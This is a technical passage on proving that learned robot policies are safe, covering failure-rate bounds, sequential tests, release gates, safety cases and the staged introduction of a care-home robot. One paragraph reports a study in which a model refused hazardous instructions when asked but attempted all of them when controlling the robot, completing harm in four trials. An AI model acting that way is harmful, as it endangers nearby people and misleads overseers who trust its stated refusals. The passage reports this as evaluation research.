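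Changing what counts as an independent trial can more than double the upper bound on a failure rate. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) re-ran AI agents' programs under restricted conditions and found none that changed from accepted to rejected. For a subset covering 25 tasks, the upper bound on the rejection rate was 4.95% if every program counted as independent. If only the tasks were independent, the upper bound on the share of tasks with a rejection was 11.29%. Only 91 tasks of this kind were available, and even with no rejections on any of them, the bound would have been 3.24%, above the 3% the study was testing for. Running more programs on the same tasks wouldn't have lowered that bound.

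### Trials cut short by an intervention

Suppose a carer sees the robot's arm swing towards a resident and presses the emergency stop before anyone is hurt. Nobody knows whether the arm would have stopped on its own, so recording the run as safe gives the policy credit for the carer's intervention. Discarding the run also makes the policy look too safe, because carers step in when a run looks dangerous, and those runs are the most likely to have ended badly.

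Yang and colleagues treat the outcome of a run as unknown if an intervention leaves it unresolved. If k of n runs end in known harm and another m are unresolved, the share that would have ended in harm without intervention lies between k/n and (k + m)/n. In their illustration, 500 runs include no known harm and 12 interruptions, so the range for those 500 runs is 0 to 2.4%. To bound the robot's true rate conservatively, they count all 12 as harmful and calculate the exact one-sided upper limit for 12 events in 500 runs, which is about 3.9%. Counting the 12 as safe would have given a limit of 0.6%.

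The 0.6% bound applies to the robot with a carer at the emergency stop, so a home that plans to keep the carer there can use it. The 3.9% bound applies to the policy without that protection. Using the 0.6% bound to justify removing the carer would be a serious mistake.

The team can narrow the range by investigating the interruptions, for example by restaging each one with a dummy and letting the run continue. If it can justify classifying nine of the 12 as harmless, three remain, and the upper bound falls to about 1.5%. A carer's opinion that she was being careful isn't enough, because, as Yang and colleagues note, calling an intervention precautionary doesn't establish that the outcome would have been safe. A policy that chooses its actions partly at random may behave differently in the restaged run, so the team should restage each interruption several times.

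Unresolved cases can raise an upper bound a great deal. In the coding-agent study, 13 programs in the subset could not be evaluated. Counting them as rejections raised the upper bound from 4.95% to 27.17%.

The number of interruptions also depends on who or what decides to intervene. If a more nervous supervisor had stopped 40 of the 500 runs, the conservative bound would be about 10% for the same policy. Yang and colleagues mention a similar problem with self-driving cars, where records of human takeovers vary with reporting practice. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that measures based on automatic monitors are highly sensitive to the monitor's calibration and threshold, and recommends reporting the monitor's specification with any such measure.

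That survey defines the intervention rate as the share of time spent under intervention, averaged over runs. If each run lasted one minute and each of the 12 interruptions lasted two seconds, the rate would be 0.08%, although 2.4% of runs were interrupted. A supplier could truthfully quote either figure, so the home should ask which one it is getting.

### Stopping early without fooling yourself

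Robot trials are slow, so a team comparing two policies will want to stop as soon as the winner is clear. But ordinary statistical tests limit the chance of a false positive only if the team fixes the number of runs in advance and tests the data once. If the team tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first "significant" difference, a 5% chance of a false positive rises to about 14%.

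Fixed tests can also take a long time. Yang and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 354 runs of each policy.

A sequential test accounts for repeated looks at the results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP, for runs that end in success or failure. The team sets the maximum number of runs and the permitted chance of a false result, and the method spreads that chance evenly over the runs. Before the first run, a program works out which pairs of success counts, one for each policy, justify stopping at each point. STEP needed up to 32% fewer runs than earlier sequential tests.

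On a real two-armed robot, an early version of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% of 50 runs, and a later version succeeded in 92% of 50. STEP would have identified the better version after 19 to 23 runs of each, depending on the maximum number of runs set beforehand. When two other policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 runs, STEP correctly reached no decision because the evidence of a difference was weak.

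Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to trials scored by degree. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1. After each pair of runs, it multiplies the score by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight ξ, also between 0 and 1, has to be set before that pair of runs. The test declares the new policy better if the score reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the score doesn't grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching 20 to one in 20. The team can therefore look after every run.

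Partial credit speeds this up because it distinguishes between failures, which are rarely identical. If one policy completes six of eight steps and another completes two, both count as failures under a success-or-failure score, but their partial-credit scores differ by 0.5. The researchers applied the method to results from the Toyota trials described earlier.

| Setting | Fixed plan | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
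|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, five tasks | 2,000 runs | 1,280 runs | 598 runs |
| Real robot, five tasks | 500 runs | 376 runs | 286 runs |

In simulation, N-SCORE needed 70% fewer runs than the fixed plan and 53% fewer than STEP. On the real robot, it needed 43% and 24% fewer. In a simulated fruit-sorting task, it needed 18 runs of each policy, compared with 77 for STEP. It still requires independent runs, so doing all the comparisons in one afternoon remains a problem.

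### Why this does not shorten a rare-event proof

Sequential tests show which of two policies is better, but both may be too dangerous. The partial credit also measures progress on the task, so a robot that completes all eight steps gets full marks even if it brushes a resident's face on the way.

A team could design a sequential test for the violation rate itself, but it wouldn't reduce the number of clean runs needed. Suppose the evidence score has to reach 20 to reject a violation rate of 1% or more. A robot with a 1% rate completes 99% of its runs cleanly, so a fair test can multiply the score by at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01, after each clean run. At that rate, the score takes 299 clean runs to reach 20, the same number the zero-failure rule requires.

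Sequential tests save runs when the results differ a lot, which they don't in a series of clean runs. Even comparisons between policies take more runs when successes are rare. In a simulated block-stacking task where one policy succeeded in 3% of runs and the other never did, the sequential test STEP needed 225 runs of each to tell them apart.

Stopping early is still useful for rejecting a bad robot. If three of the first 20 runs break a safety limit, the team has no reason to do the other 279. A robot with a 1% violation rate would do that badly in only about one in a thousand sets of 20 runs.

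### The case against relying on tests alone

These figures support a general argument about high safety targets.

1. The claim is that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million hours.
2. If the team has no evidence except the trials, it needs about three million clean hours to support that claim at 95% confidence.
3. Those hours count only if they represent normal use and the robot stays the same throughout.
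4. No team can run a robot for that long before releasing it.

Tests alone therefore cannot establish the claim before release. Yang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about high-integrity safety functions, and cite a similar argument that self-driving cars may never drive enough test miles to prove that the rate of rare accidents is low enough.

Loosening the target doesn't help much. The target is arguably too strict, since it comes from a rating for safety functions and nobody expects a policy to meet it. But even if the care home would accept one serious injury every ten years, it would have to run the robot for 30 years without a serious injury to show that they are rarer than that. The third premise adds to the difficulty, because the supplier will probably replace the weights within months.

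The argument's weak point is its reliance on trial results alone. A team usually knows other things about a robot, and there are four common ways to use that knowledge.

### What the replies assume

**Independent protections.** A dangerous movement hurts someone only if the protective stop also fails, and the team can test the two separately. Suppose 299 clean runs show that the arm makes a dangerous reach in fewer than 1% of handovers, and 2,995 successful stops show that the stop fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, a resident is hit in fewer than one handover in 100,000, or about once in 4.6 years. Proving this directly would take about 300,000 clean handovers. The stop tests are quick because a technician doesn't have to wait for the policy to do something dangerous. At half a minute each, they take 25 hours. (The chance that both bounds are correct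 is at least 90%, slightly less than for either one.)

This reply assumes that the stop fails independently of the policy. Suppose that in one of every 100 dangerous reaches, the resident is under a blanket that hides her from both the policy and the sensor that triggers the stop. The predicted collision rate then rises elevenfold, to about one every five months. Testing the stop with an upright dummy will not reveal this problem. Gao and colleagues warn that shared sensing or timing faults, such as an outdated position estimate, can defeat several safeguards at once.

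Even so, this is the strongest of the four replies because it replaces an untestable claim with two that a team can test. It also fits experience with self-driving cars, where, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), reliability in rare situations has come from mechanisms throughout the system, not from any one kind of model or more data alone. Some hazards, though, may have no second barrier. For example, a stop that reacts to people won't help if the robot picks up disinfectant instead of water.

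If the arm is too light and slow to cause anything worse than a bruise, the home doesn't have to prove that contact is extremely rare. Engineers can show that the arm meets this condition by measuring force and pressure, without waiting for accidents. This argument holds only if the force and pressure limits suit the people the robot might touch, and the published limits come from healthy adults of working age. It also covers only harm caused by force, not harm from a spilled drink, a trip over the base or the wrong cup.

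A computer can run three million simulated deliveries, and a program can search for the dangerous ones. But a run without failures only bounds the policy's failure rate in the simulator. If a real blanket confuses the detector once in 10,000 deliveries and the simulated blanket never does, no number of simulated runs will reveal the problem. To rule out a failure that frequent with real trials alone, the team would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The team would also have to know how often each dangerous condition occurs in the home. Methods that correct simulated results with real trials reduce ordinary errors, but a few hundred real trials will probably include no failure this rare.

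A fleet of a thousand robots working 12 hours a day accumulates three million hours in 250 days. If all of them run the same software in similar homes, and every incident is reported, their pooled record could support the claim. If staff report only half the incidents, a record with no reported incidents supports an upper bound on the incident rate that is twice as high.

An average failure rate can also hide a home where the robot is dangerous. If one home in the thousand has a failure every 1,000 hours and the others have none, the fleet as a whole still has one per million hours, while residents of that home face one about every 83 days. Yang and colleagues give a milder example, in which success rates of 88%, 86% and 72% at three sites average out to 82%. They recommend reporting each site's rate alongside the average. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) recommends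 comparing outcomes by hardware, calibration and software version when failures rise after a new policy release. Splitting the data in these ways gives more relevant bounds, but they are weaker because each group has fewer hours.

Fleet data also arrive only after release, so they cannot support a safety claim for the first homes to use the robot. When a supplier installs new weights, hours logged under the old policy count only if the supplier can show that the new policy is no more dangerous.

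## The release decision and gradual introduction among people

After the trials, someone has to decide whether the robot may hand a cup to a resident. The team should set the criteria before it sees the results, because almost any result can look good enough to people who have worked on the robot for months.

### A gate that averages cannot pass

Yang and colleagues propose a release gate with three conditions:

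min LCB[p_succ(s)] ≥ τ_succ

max UCB[p_unsafe(s)] ≤ τ_unsafe

max Q₀.₉₉[T_loop(s)] ≤ T_deadline

Here, s is a safety-critical scenario cell, and each minimum or maximum runs over all such cells. LCB is the lower confidence bound on the success rate, and UCB is the upper confidence bound on the rate of unsafe actions. Q₀.₉₉ is the time within which 99% of control cycles finish, from sensing to movement. The thresholds τ and the deadline come from the risk analysis.

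The release decision depends on the success rate in the conditions where the policy performs worst, because good results elsewhere can hide poor ones there. Yang and colleagues describe a warehouse policy that succeeds 96% of the time overall but only 78% of the time in low light with partly hidden shelves, conditions that make up 5% of its work. If the threshold is 90%, the policy does not advance until the team collects more data, improves the lighting or excludes that situation from the operating domain.

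Success and safety also need separate conditions, because even the safest high-scoring policy that Fan and colleagues tested broke a limit in 18% of its simulated runs.

A robot must pass every cell in the gate, so adding cells doesn't make a dangerous robot more likely to pass. If its true violation rate in any one cell is at or above the limit, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that cell, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing the gate. But adding cells does make a good robot more likely to fail. Suppose a robot is tested in ten safety-critical cells with a limit of 1%, and its true rate is 0.1% in each. With 299 runs per cell and no violations allowed, it has about a 5% chance of passing all ten. With 773 runs per cell and up to three violations allowed in each, it has about a 92% chance, but the 7,730 runs take 773 hours at six minutes each. This is a good reason to keep the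 operating domain small at first, since every task or place left out removes cells.

### Two models with 1,000 trials each

Yang and colleagues illustrate the gate with a hypothetical choice between two models for a warehouse picking robot. Each model has been tested in 1,000 trials with people present.

| | Model A | Model B | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 94% | 91% | A lower bound in each cell |
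| Unsafe actions | 12 | 2 | |
| Upper bound on unsafe rate | 1.91% | 0.60% | At most 1% |
| 99th-percentile loop time | 180 ms | 60 ms | At most 100 ms |

Model A fails on safety and on timing. Its observed rate of unsafe actions, 1.2%, is already above the limit. Its control loop is 80 milliseconds too slow, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers another 13 centimetres in that time. Compared with B, it completes 30 more picks but takes 10 more unsafe actions.

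Model B meets both of those limits but still can't be released, because 91% is an average. Suppose the trials covered ten cells of 100 runs each, with 93% success in nine and 73% in the tenth. The average would be 91%, but the lower bound on the success rate in the tenth cell would be about 65%.

The same objection applies to model B's two unsafe actions, which the example pools over all 1,000 trials. If both happened in one cell of 100 runs, the upper bound for that cell would be about 6%. Even a cell with no unsafe actions in 100 runs has an upper bound of 3%. Meeting the 1% limit takes several hundred runs per cell, so B's 1,000 trials can be enough only if they cover one or two cells.

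The timing condition is also weaker than it looks, because a policy that runs five times a second and misses its deadline in 1% of cycles misses it three times a minute. Where safety depends on a deadline, Yang and colleagues ask for either a justified worst-case time or an independent fallback that acts in time when the policy doesn't.

### A safety case for the care-home robot

Passing the gate shows that the robot met the required numbers in specific trials. A safety case connects those results to the release decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and a test record or calculation at the end of each branch.

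The main claim for the care-home robot might be that this robot, with these weights and settings, can hand over and collect cups, glasses and towels in the lounge between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. with an acceptably low risk of serious harm.

1. The hazard list includes everything in the lounge that could plausibly cause serious harm.
2. The robot works only inside its operating domain.
3. For every collision hazard, a stop or limit that doesn't depend on the policy prevents serious harm.
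4. Where safety depends on the policy's choices, trials have shown that dangerous choices are rarer than a limit set beforehand.
5. The trials resembled normal operation.
6. Staff can step in when something goes wrong.
7. The team will notice when a change makes the evidence out of date.

If all seven hold, and the limits themselves are acceptable, the main claim follows. Each is open to attack.

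Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, but the team can count how often trials reveal a new one. If residents did something unforeseen in each of the last three sessions, the list is probably still missing something. A month without surprises is better evidence that the list is complete, although a month is too short to reveal much about events that happen once a year.

Staff enforce several boundaries of the operating domain, including the rule that the robot must be docked when children visit, and they will sometimes forget. The case should therefore state what happens when a child walks in while the robot is undocked. A low speed limit near anything that moves is a better safeguard than a posted reminder.

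The scanner and the rated stop, which work independently of the policy, are the best-supported part of the argument, but they cover only some hazards. Yang and colleagues suggest calculating the share of intolerable hazards that have a barrier independent of the policy. If the home has 12 such hazards and nine have these barriers, the share is 75%. A policy update can undo the safety case for the other three. The share doesn't measure risk, because one of those three could be the most dangerous hazard.

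A supplier's evidence that its model recognises dangerous requests isn't enough to show that the robot will refuse them. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) describes a model that, when asked before the robot moved, declined all 15 hazardous instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. When the same model controlled the robot, it attempted all 15 hazardous instructions. It completed the harm in four trials and failed in the other 11 because the robot fumbled.

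The result also suggests asking the model the question before every delivery and blocking the movement if it refuses. But a model that misses one hazardous request in five could still have correctly refused all 15. The tray with shaped compartments is better evidence for this premise because it leaves the policy fewer dangerous options.

**Similarity of the trials to normal use.** *SURE* (2026), which reports success rates for robot arms on table-top tasks, states that those rates do not measure operational safety or justify unsupervised use around people. The home's own trials are much closer to normal use, but a resident who knows that four people are watching her may behave better than she does on an ordinary day.

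Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button doesn't prove that staff have effective control. An arm moving at half a metre per second crosses the last 40 centimetres to a face in 0.8 seconds, and a carer has to notice, decide and reach the button in that time. Carers can clean up a spill, take away the wrong cup or end a confused encounter, but the safety case shouldn't rely on them to prevent a collision.

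A new cleaning product can change how far the robot slides when it brakes, and the cleaner has no reason to tell anyone. If the release decision relies on a known stopping distance, the site needs scheduled measurements as well as a rule about reporting changes.

After these attacks, the original claim is too broad. The evidence could support a narrower claim that the robot may deliver items at low speed from a tray loaded by staff, with a carer within call and a monthly braking test. The home would need separate arguments for anything more.

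### AMLAS, SACE and UL 4600

Teams can base the structure of a safety case on *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out a process and reusable argument patterns for learned components. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. For a person detector in the lounge, the team might set a maximum miss rate for people under blankets at the requirements stage, and would then have to show at the data stage that the training images include such people.

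*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector that triggers a car's emergency brake. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of safety evidence for this one component. A care-home robot that depends on a VLA as well as a person detector would need much more.

According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS assumes offline supervised learning and always bases its safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness. The learning assumption roughly holds for a policy trained once on recordings, but not for one that keeps learning by trial and error. Performance requirements are also hard to write for a policy whose actions are harmful in some contexts but not in others.

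SACE, a companion framework, covers the whole autonomous system, including its operating domain, hazardous scenarios, design, how it handles failures and what it does when it leaves its usual domain. The care home needs this wider view because a robot with a perfect person detector could still block a fire exit.

UL 4600 is an American standard written mainly for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but it doesn't prescribe a particular test or pass mark. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* recommends adapting UL 4600 and AMLAS to robots that handle objects, with a safety argument that developers update as incidents occur.

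### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that a person asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks engineers should look for ways the system could be unsafe instead.

In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the work on the safety case was full of errors and had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

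Every approval involves an argument, and writing it down lets outsiders find the weak step, but only if an outsider looks. The supplier wants a sale, the integrator wants to finish, and by this stage the home's manager has probably told the families that a robot is coming, so all three have reasons to favor release.

The home could pay someone from outside the project to argue against releasing the robot, give that person the raw logs, and require a written reply to each objection. It also helps to fix the gate's thresholds before the trials, so that the team can't decide after seeing the results that 2% is acceptable. Neither measure guarantees that the argument for release is correct, but even a long safety case deserves very little weight if nobody has tried to find flaws in it.

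### From the factory to the lounge

On-site introduction has five stages. Each stage has one accountable person, following Yang and colleagues' argument that a safety-critical decision needs at least one party to carry it out and exactly one owner with the final say. Anyone may stop the robot, but only the accountable person may restart it after a stop condition.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Stop if | Accountable person |
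|---|---|---|---|
| Factory acceptance | Hazard list, agreed test plan, fixed hardware and software versions | A protective function fails, or a version differs from the list | Manufacturer's test manager |
| Site acceptance | Signed factory results, inspection after transport | Calibration, stopping distance or network delay is outside its limit | Integrator's commissioning engineer |
| Operation without people | Signed site results, locked lounge, instrumented dummy | The arm hits the dummy's head, or the robot leaves its permitted area | Integrator's commissioning engineer |
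| Supervised operation with people | Release gate passed in every safety-critical cell, ethical review, trained staff | The robot touches someone other than through the item, picks up a forbidden item or fails to stop | Home's safety lead |
| Limited unsupervised operation | Clean supervised record, working alarms, successful incident drill | Any of the above, a monitoring fault, or no carer within call | Home's manager |

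A representative of the home watches the manufacturer trigger each protective function at the factory, where faults are cheapest to fix. Both sides also record the exact weights, other software and firmware, calibration, safety controller settings and operating domain that they tested. Yang and colleagues treat all of these together as the unit that the team approves.

Site acceptance repeats the tests whose results transport or the building could affect. A bump in the lorry can knock a camera out of alignment, and the lounge carpet may grip the wheels differently from the factory floor. If the robot stopped in 45 centimetres at the factory but needs 60 in the lounge, the engineer has to find out why before anyone enlarges the protective zone.

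While residents are out of the room, the team tests the safety-critical cells with the dummy and applies the release gate to the results. Cells that depend on human behaviour also need runs with trained staff, who take part only after the dummy tests have succeeded. The team should also rehearse an incident by picking one sudden movement from the logs and trying to reconstruct what the cameras recorded, what the policy proposed, how the safety filter changed it and which software version was running. Yang and colleagues treat a missing record or an unclear owner as grounds for refusing release, even if the success rate hasn't changed.

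Supervised operation starts with a few residents for a few hours a day, with one carer whose only job is to watch. Yang and colleagues recommend reviewing an assisted-living robot beforehand with residents, caregivers, visiting families, maintenance staff and bystanders. The team sets thresholds for how reliably the robot detects a stop command, how quickly it reaches a safe state, how well it serves people with different levels of mobility and how much work it creates for staff. The team also records workarounds, such as a carer moving a footstool each time so that the robot can get past.

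In the last stage, no one watches each delivery, but the hours and tasks stay limited. A month of supervised work at 60 handovers a day provides 1,800 handovers. If none includes a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.17%. If the carer stopped five of them and nobody can tell how they would have ended, the bound rises to nearly 0.6%, or up to one violation every three days. The home might accept that rate for spilled water but shouldn't accept it for contact with a face, so these figures support unsupervised operation only if other evidence covers the severe hazards.

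Alarms need to sound early enough for someone to act. Yang and colleagues give the rule

τ ≤ x_lim − ε − ρH

where τ is the alarm level, x_lim is the unacceptable level, ε is the measurement error, ρ is the fastest rate at which the problem can grow and H is the time needed to respond. Suppose a robot's position error must stay below 50 centimetres, grows by at most 2 centimetres a day as dust builds up on a sensor, and a technician needs seven days to come. Ignoring measurement error, the alarm has to sound at 36 centimetres or less. If the error could grow by 8 centimetres a day, no alarm level would leave enough time, and the home would need a faster technician or a cleaner sensor. Only the person who accepted the risk should be able to relax an alarm level, since staff who are tired of alarms will always have a reason to.

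### What Agility Robotics has documented

Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids for warehouses and factories, describes a similar sequence in *Built for the Real World*. Early versions of its robot Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller, which created a new hazard. Agility later put a safety controller on board, added a controlled stop before power-off and gave customers' staff a control pendant. Even so, it has kept every deployed robot behind physical barriers.

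Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a robot that is supposed to work near people without barriers, in September 2026. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026) adds that a partner, FORT Robotics, will supply a stop pendant and systems that extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors. Shipping is due to start in 2027.

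The company says it has logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. This record is substantial but is weak evidence that the robots can work safely without barriers, because a robot behind a wall can misjudge where people are without hurting anyone. Even if those hours had included no dangerous failures, they would support an upper limit of only about one dangerous failure per 22,000 hours. At that limit, a warehouse with 150 robots running 12 hours a day could have one about every 12 days. None of these accounts gives the detector's miss rate or the number of incidents in the 65,000 hours.

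Agility Robotics wants its robots to enter homes only after other settings. In *The Realistic Pathway to Home*, the company calls for formal hazard assessments validated by third parties and says that a robot that works 95% of the time isn't good enough. This argument suits a company that sells to warehouses, but it is also reasonable.

### What 1X has documented

1X, a Norwegian-American company, is putting its robots in homes first. When it announced a prototype of its humanoid NEO, 1X (2024) said that safety allowed it to put the robot in homes and gather feedback there. In an account of its factory, 1X describes gearless motors, a soft exterior and an analysis of how each design could fail and what the effects would be. These measures correspond to safe design and factory acceptance.

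Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that 1X's home robot NEO should reach American homes in late 2026 and that operators would steer it at first. Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* explains that when NEO encounters an unfamiliar task, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset takes over and sees the home through the robot's cameras. An unofficial profile, Robots In Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, says that the owner must approve each session and can put rooms off limits.

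Remote operation is a sensible form of supervised operation if the robot can stop safely on its own when the connection drops. It also makes the policy's safety harder to judge. If operators steer a robot for 700 of 1,000 hours, only the other 300 test the policy, and those are probably the easier hours because operators take over for hard tasks. If no dangerous failure occurs in those 300 hours, they support an upper limit of one per 100 hours. A company that wants to withdraw its operators should therefore publish separate figures for remote and autonomous operation.

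In a care home, a robot's remote operator would be a stranger looking at residents, some of whom couldn't consent. An article in The Robot Report nonetheless suggests eldercare as a use for remotely operated humanoids, and calls for the robot maker 1X to be open about when a person is in control.

### What critics find missing

Few of the industry's videos disclose whether the robot is acting autonomously or being operated remotely. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from Figure, were described as showing a robot acting autonomously, and one was partly labelled. Five had no disclosure, and the site couldn't check the one from 1X. Agility calls undisclosed remote operation a "deceptively disguised trick".

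Koetsier (2026) says in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that safety standards for humanoids outside barriers are nowhere near ready. He quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in the systems needed to learn from every failure. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so Cass has a commercial interest in this view. It is still fair to expect makers to learn from every failure, and a maker could meet that demand by publishing what went wrong, how often, and what it changed.

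The two companies disagree about where the evidence for releasing robots into homes should come from. Factory hours are safer to collect, but they include no toddlers and no one asleep under a blanket. Home hours are more relevant, but the household bears the risk while the company learns. A light robot, a local protective stop and informed adults could justify starting in some homes. Frail residents who can't easily move away or refuse are a poor choice for the first group.

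### Why one site's evidence may not hold at another

A supplier may tell the care home that its robots succeed 82% of the time across three other sites, but the rates at those sites could be 88%, 86% and 72%, as in the earlier illustration from Yang and colleagues. If the home required 80%, the average would meet the requirement even though the third site did not. The average also depends on how much work each site does. If the third site handled only a tenth of the deliveries, the average would rise to 85.5% without any improvement there.

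In the same illustration, one policy's success rate falls as it moves towards deployment, from 94% to 91%, then 89%, then 82% in the fleet. The largest drop comes at the last step, when the robots move from the pilot to ordinary use. The numbers don't show whether the buildings, the workload or the robots caused it.

A policy's success rate can depend on which robot runs it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested flower-arranging policies on two robots that had contributed no training data. A policy trained with corrections from one robot succeeded in 47 of 60 attempts on the first test robot and 56 of 60 on the second. With corrections from eight robots, the scores were 60 and 58. The first policy's gap between the two test robots was the largest of nine such comparisons, so chance may have exaggerated it, but varied training data seems to help.

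Some evidence from one home also applies in another. The failure rate of a relay and the force of the arm at a given speed should be much the same in any lounge if the hardware and settings match. But stopping distance depends on the floor, and the rate of dangerous reaches depends on the residents. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* proposes a datasheet for each policy that lists the robots, sensors, tasks and hazards covered in training and testing. A home could use it to check whether anyone had tried the robot near a walking frame.

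A short local trial can reveal a large drop in the success rate. At the weak site, 50 runs would produce about 36 successes, enough to conclude that the true success rate is below roughly 81%. But the trial can't rule out rare harm, since 50 runs without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of almost 6%. The new home therefore needs its own results in the safety-critical cells, or a good argument that its residents and rooms resemble those already tested.

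### Changes that require new checks

Approval covers the version of the robot that the team tested, in the place and with the people it was tested for. If any of these changes, some of the test evidence no longer applies.

| Change | What to repeat | What usually still counts |
|---|---|---|
| New policy weights | All safety-critical cells, choice of items, loop timing | Calibration, stopping distance, rated stop |
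| New gripper | Calibration, stopping at full load, contact force, grasp and release | Network tests, map of the lounge |
| New floor | Stopping distance, protective zone, docking, driving near people | Choice of items, force sensor calibration |
| New users | Hazard list, contact limits, cells for those users, consent | Calibration, rated stop |
| New camera firmware | Image timing, camera calibration, person detection, cells that depend on vision | Brakes, force sensor calibration |

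The team chooses the tests by going through the safety case and listing the conditions each piece of evidence depends on. The stopping test result, for example, depends on the floor, payload and brake. If a new carpet is laid, the team has to repeat the test and redo everything that used its result, such as the size of the protective zone. The team should also repeat a few tests that it believes are unaffected. If one of those gives a different result, the list of dependencies is wrong and the team should repeat more tests.

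A team that checks only task success may approve a faulty update. Yang and colleagues imagine a camera firmware update that leaves task success at 96% but raises the 99th-percentile loop time from 72 to 128 milliseconds, exceeding the 100-millisecond deadline. They recommend either restricting the robot's motion or handing control to the safety controller, as well as halting the update and restoring the last approved version.

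For planned updates they propose four steps:

1. The new version runs in shadow mode, receiving real images and proposing actions that the robot doesn't carry out.
2. A few robots, or one restricted area, use it for real.
3. The team compares it with the old version in every scenario cell on success, unsafe actions, timing, interventions and energy use.
4. It promotes the update or rolls it back according to thresholds fixed in advance.

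Shadow mode takes few resources and puts nobody at risk, but the old policy still controls the robot. If the new policy would have reached further to the left, nobody learns how the resident would have reacted. Shadow mode results can therefore be grounds for rejecting an update, but they aren't enough to approve one.

Agility's co-founder told IMechE that the company uses field data to improve a simulation, tests changes there and then sends them to working robots. This is a good start, but a simulator can't show how an update behaves on a type of carpet it has never included. A robot that learns on its own, as 1X says NEO is starting to do, raises a harder problem, because its policy could drift from the approved version without anyone issuing an update. The maker can avoid this by letting robots collect experience while keeping their weights fixed until a new version passes the release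 gate.

A robot's overall success rate can also change without an update. In another example from Yang and colleagues, a robot's success rate in each of four kinds of work stays the same, but its hardest work grows from 5% to 20% of the total. Overall success falls from 96.2% to 94.25%, below a service target of 95%. The same could happen in the care home if more residents started asking for drinks in the evening, when the light is poor.

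The team should also track how narrowly the robot passes. Yang and colleagues describe a cell with four unsafe actions in 1,500 runs at release, which puts the upper bound on the unsafe-action rate at 0.61%. In a later check, there are ten in 2,000, which raises the bound to 0.85%, and the loop time has risen from 60 to 88 milliseconds. Both results still meet the limits of 1% and 100 milliseconds. The increase in unsafe actions could be due to chance, but the home would do well to investigate while the robot is still passing.
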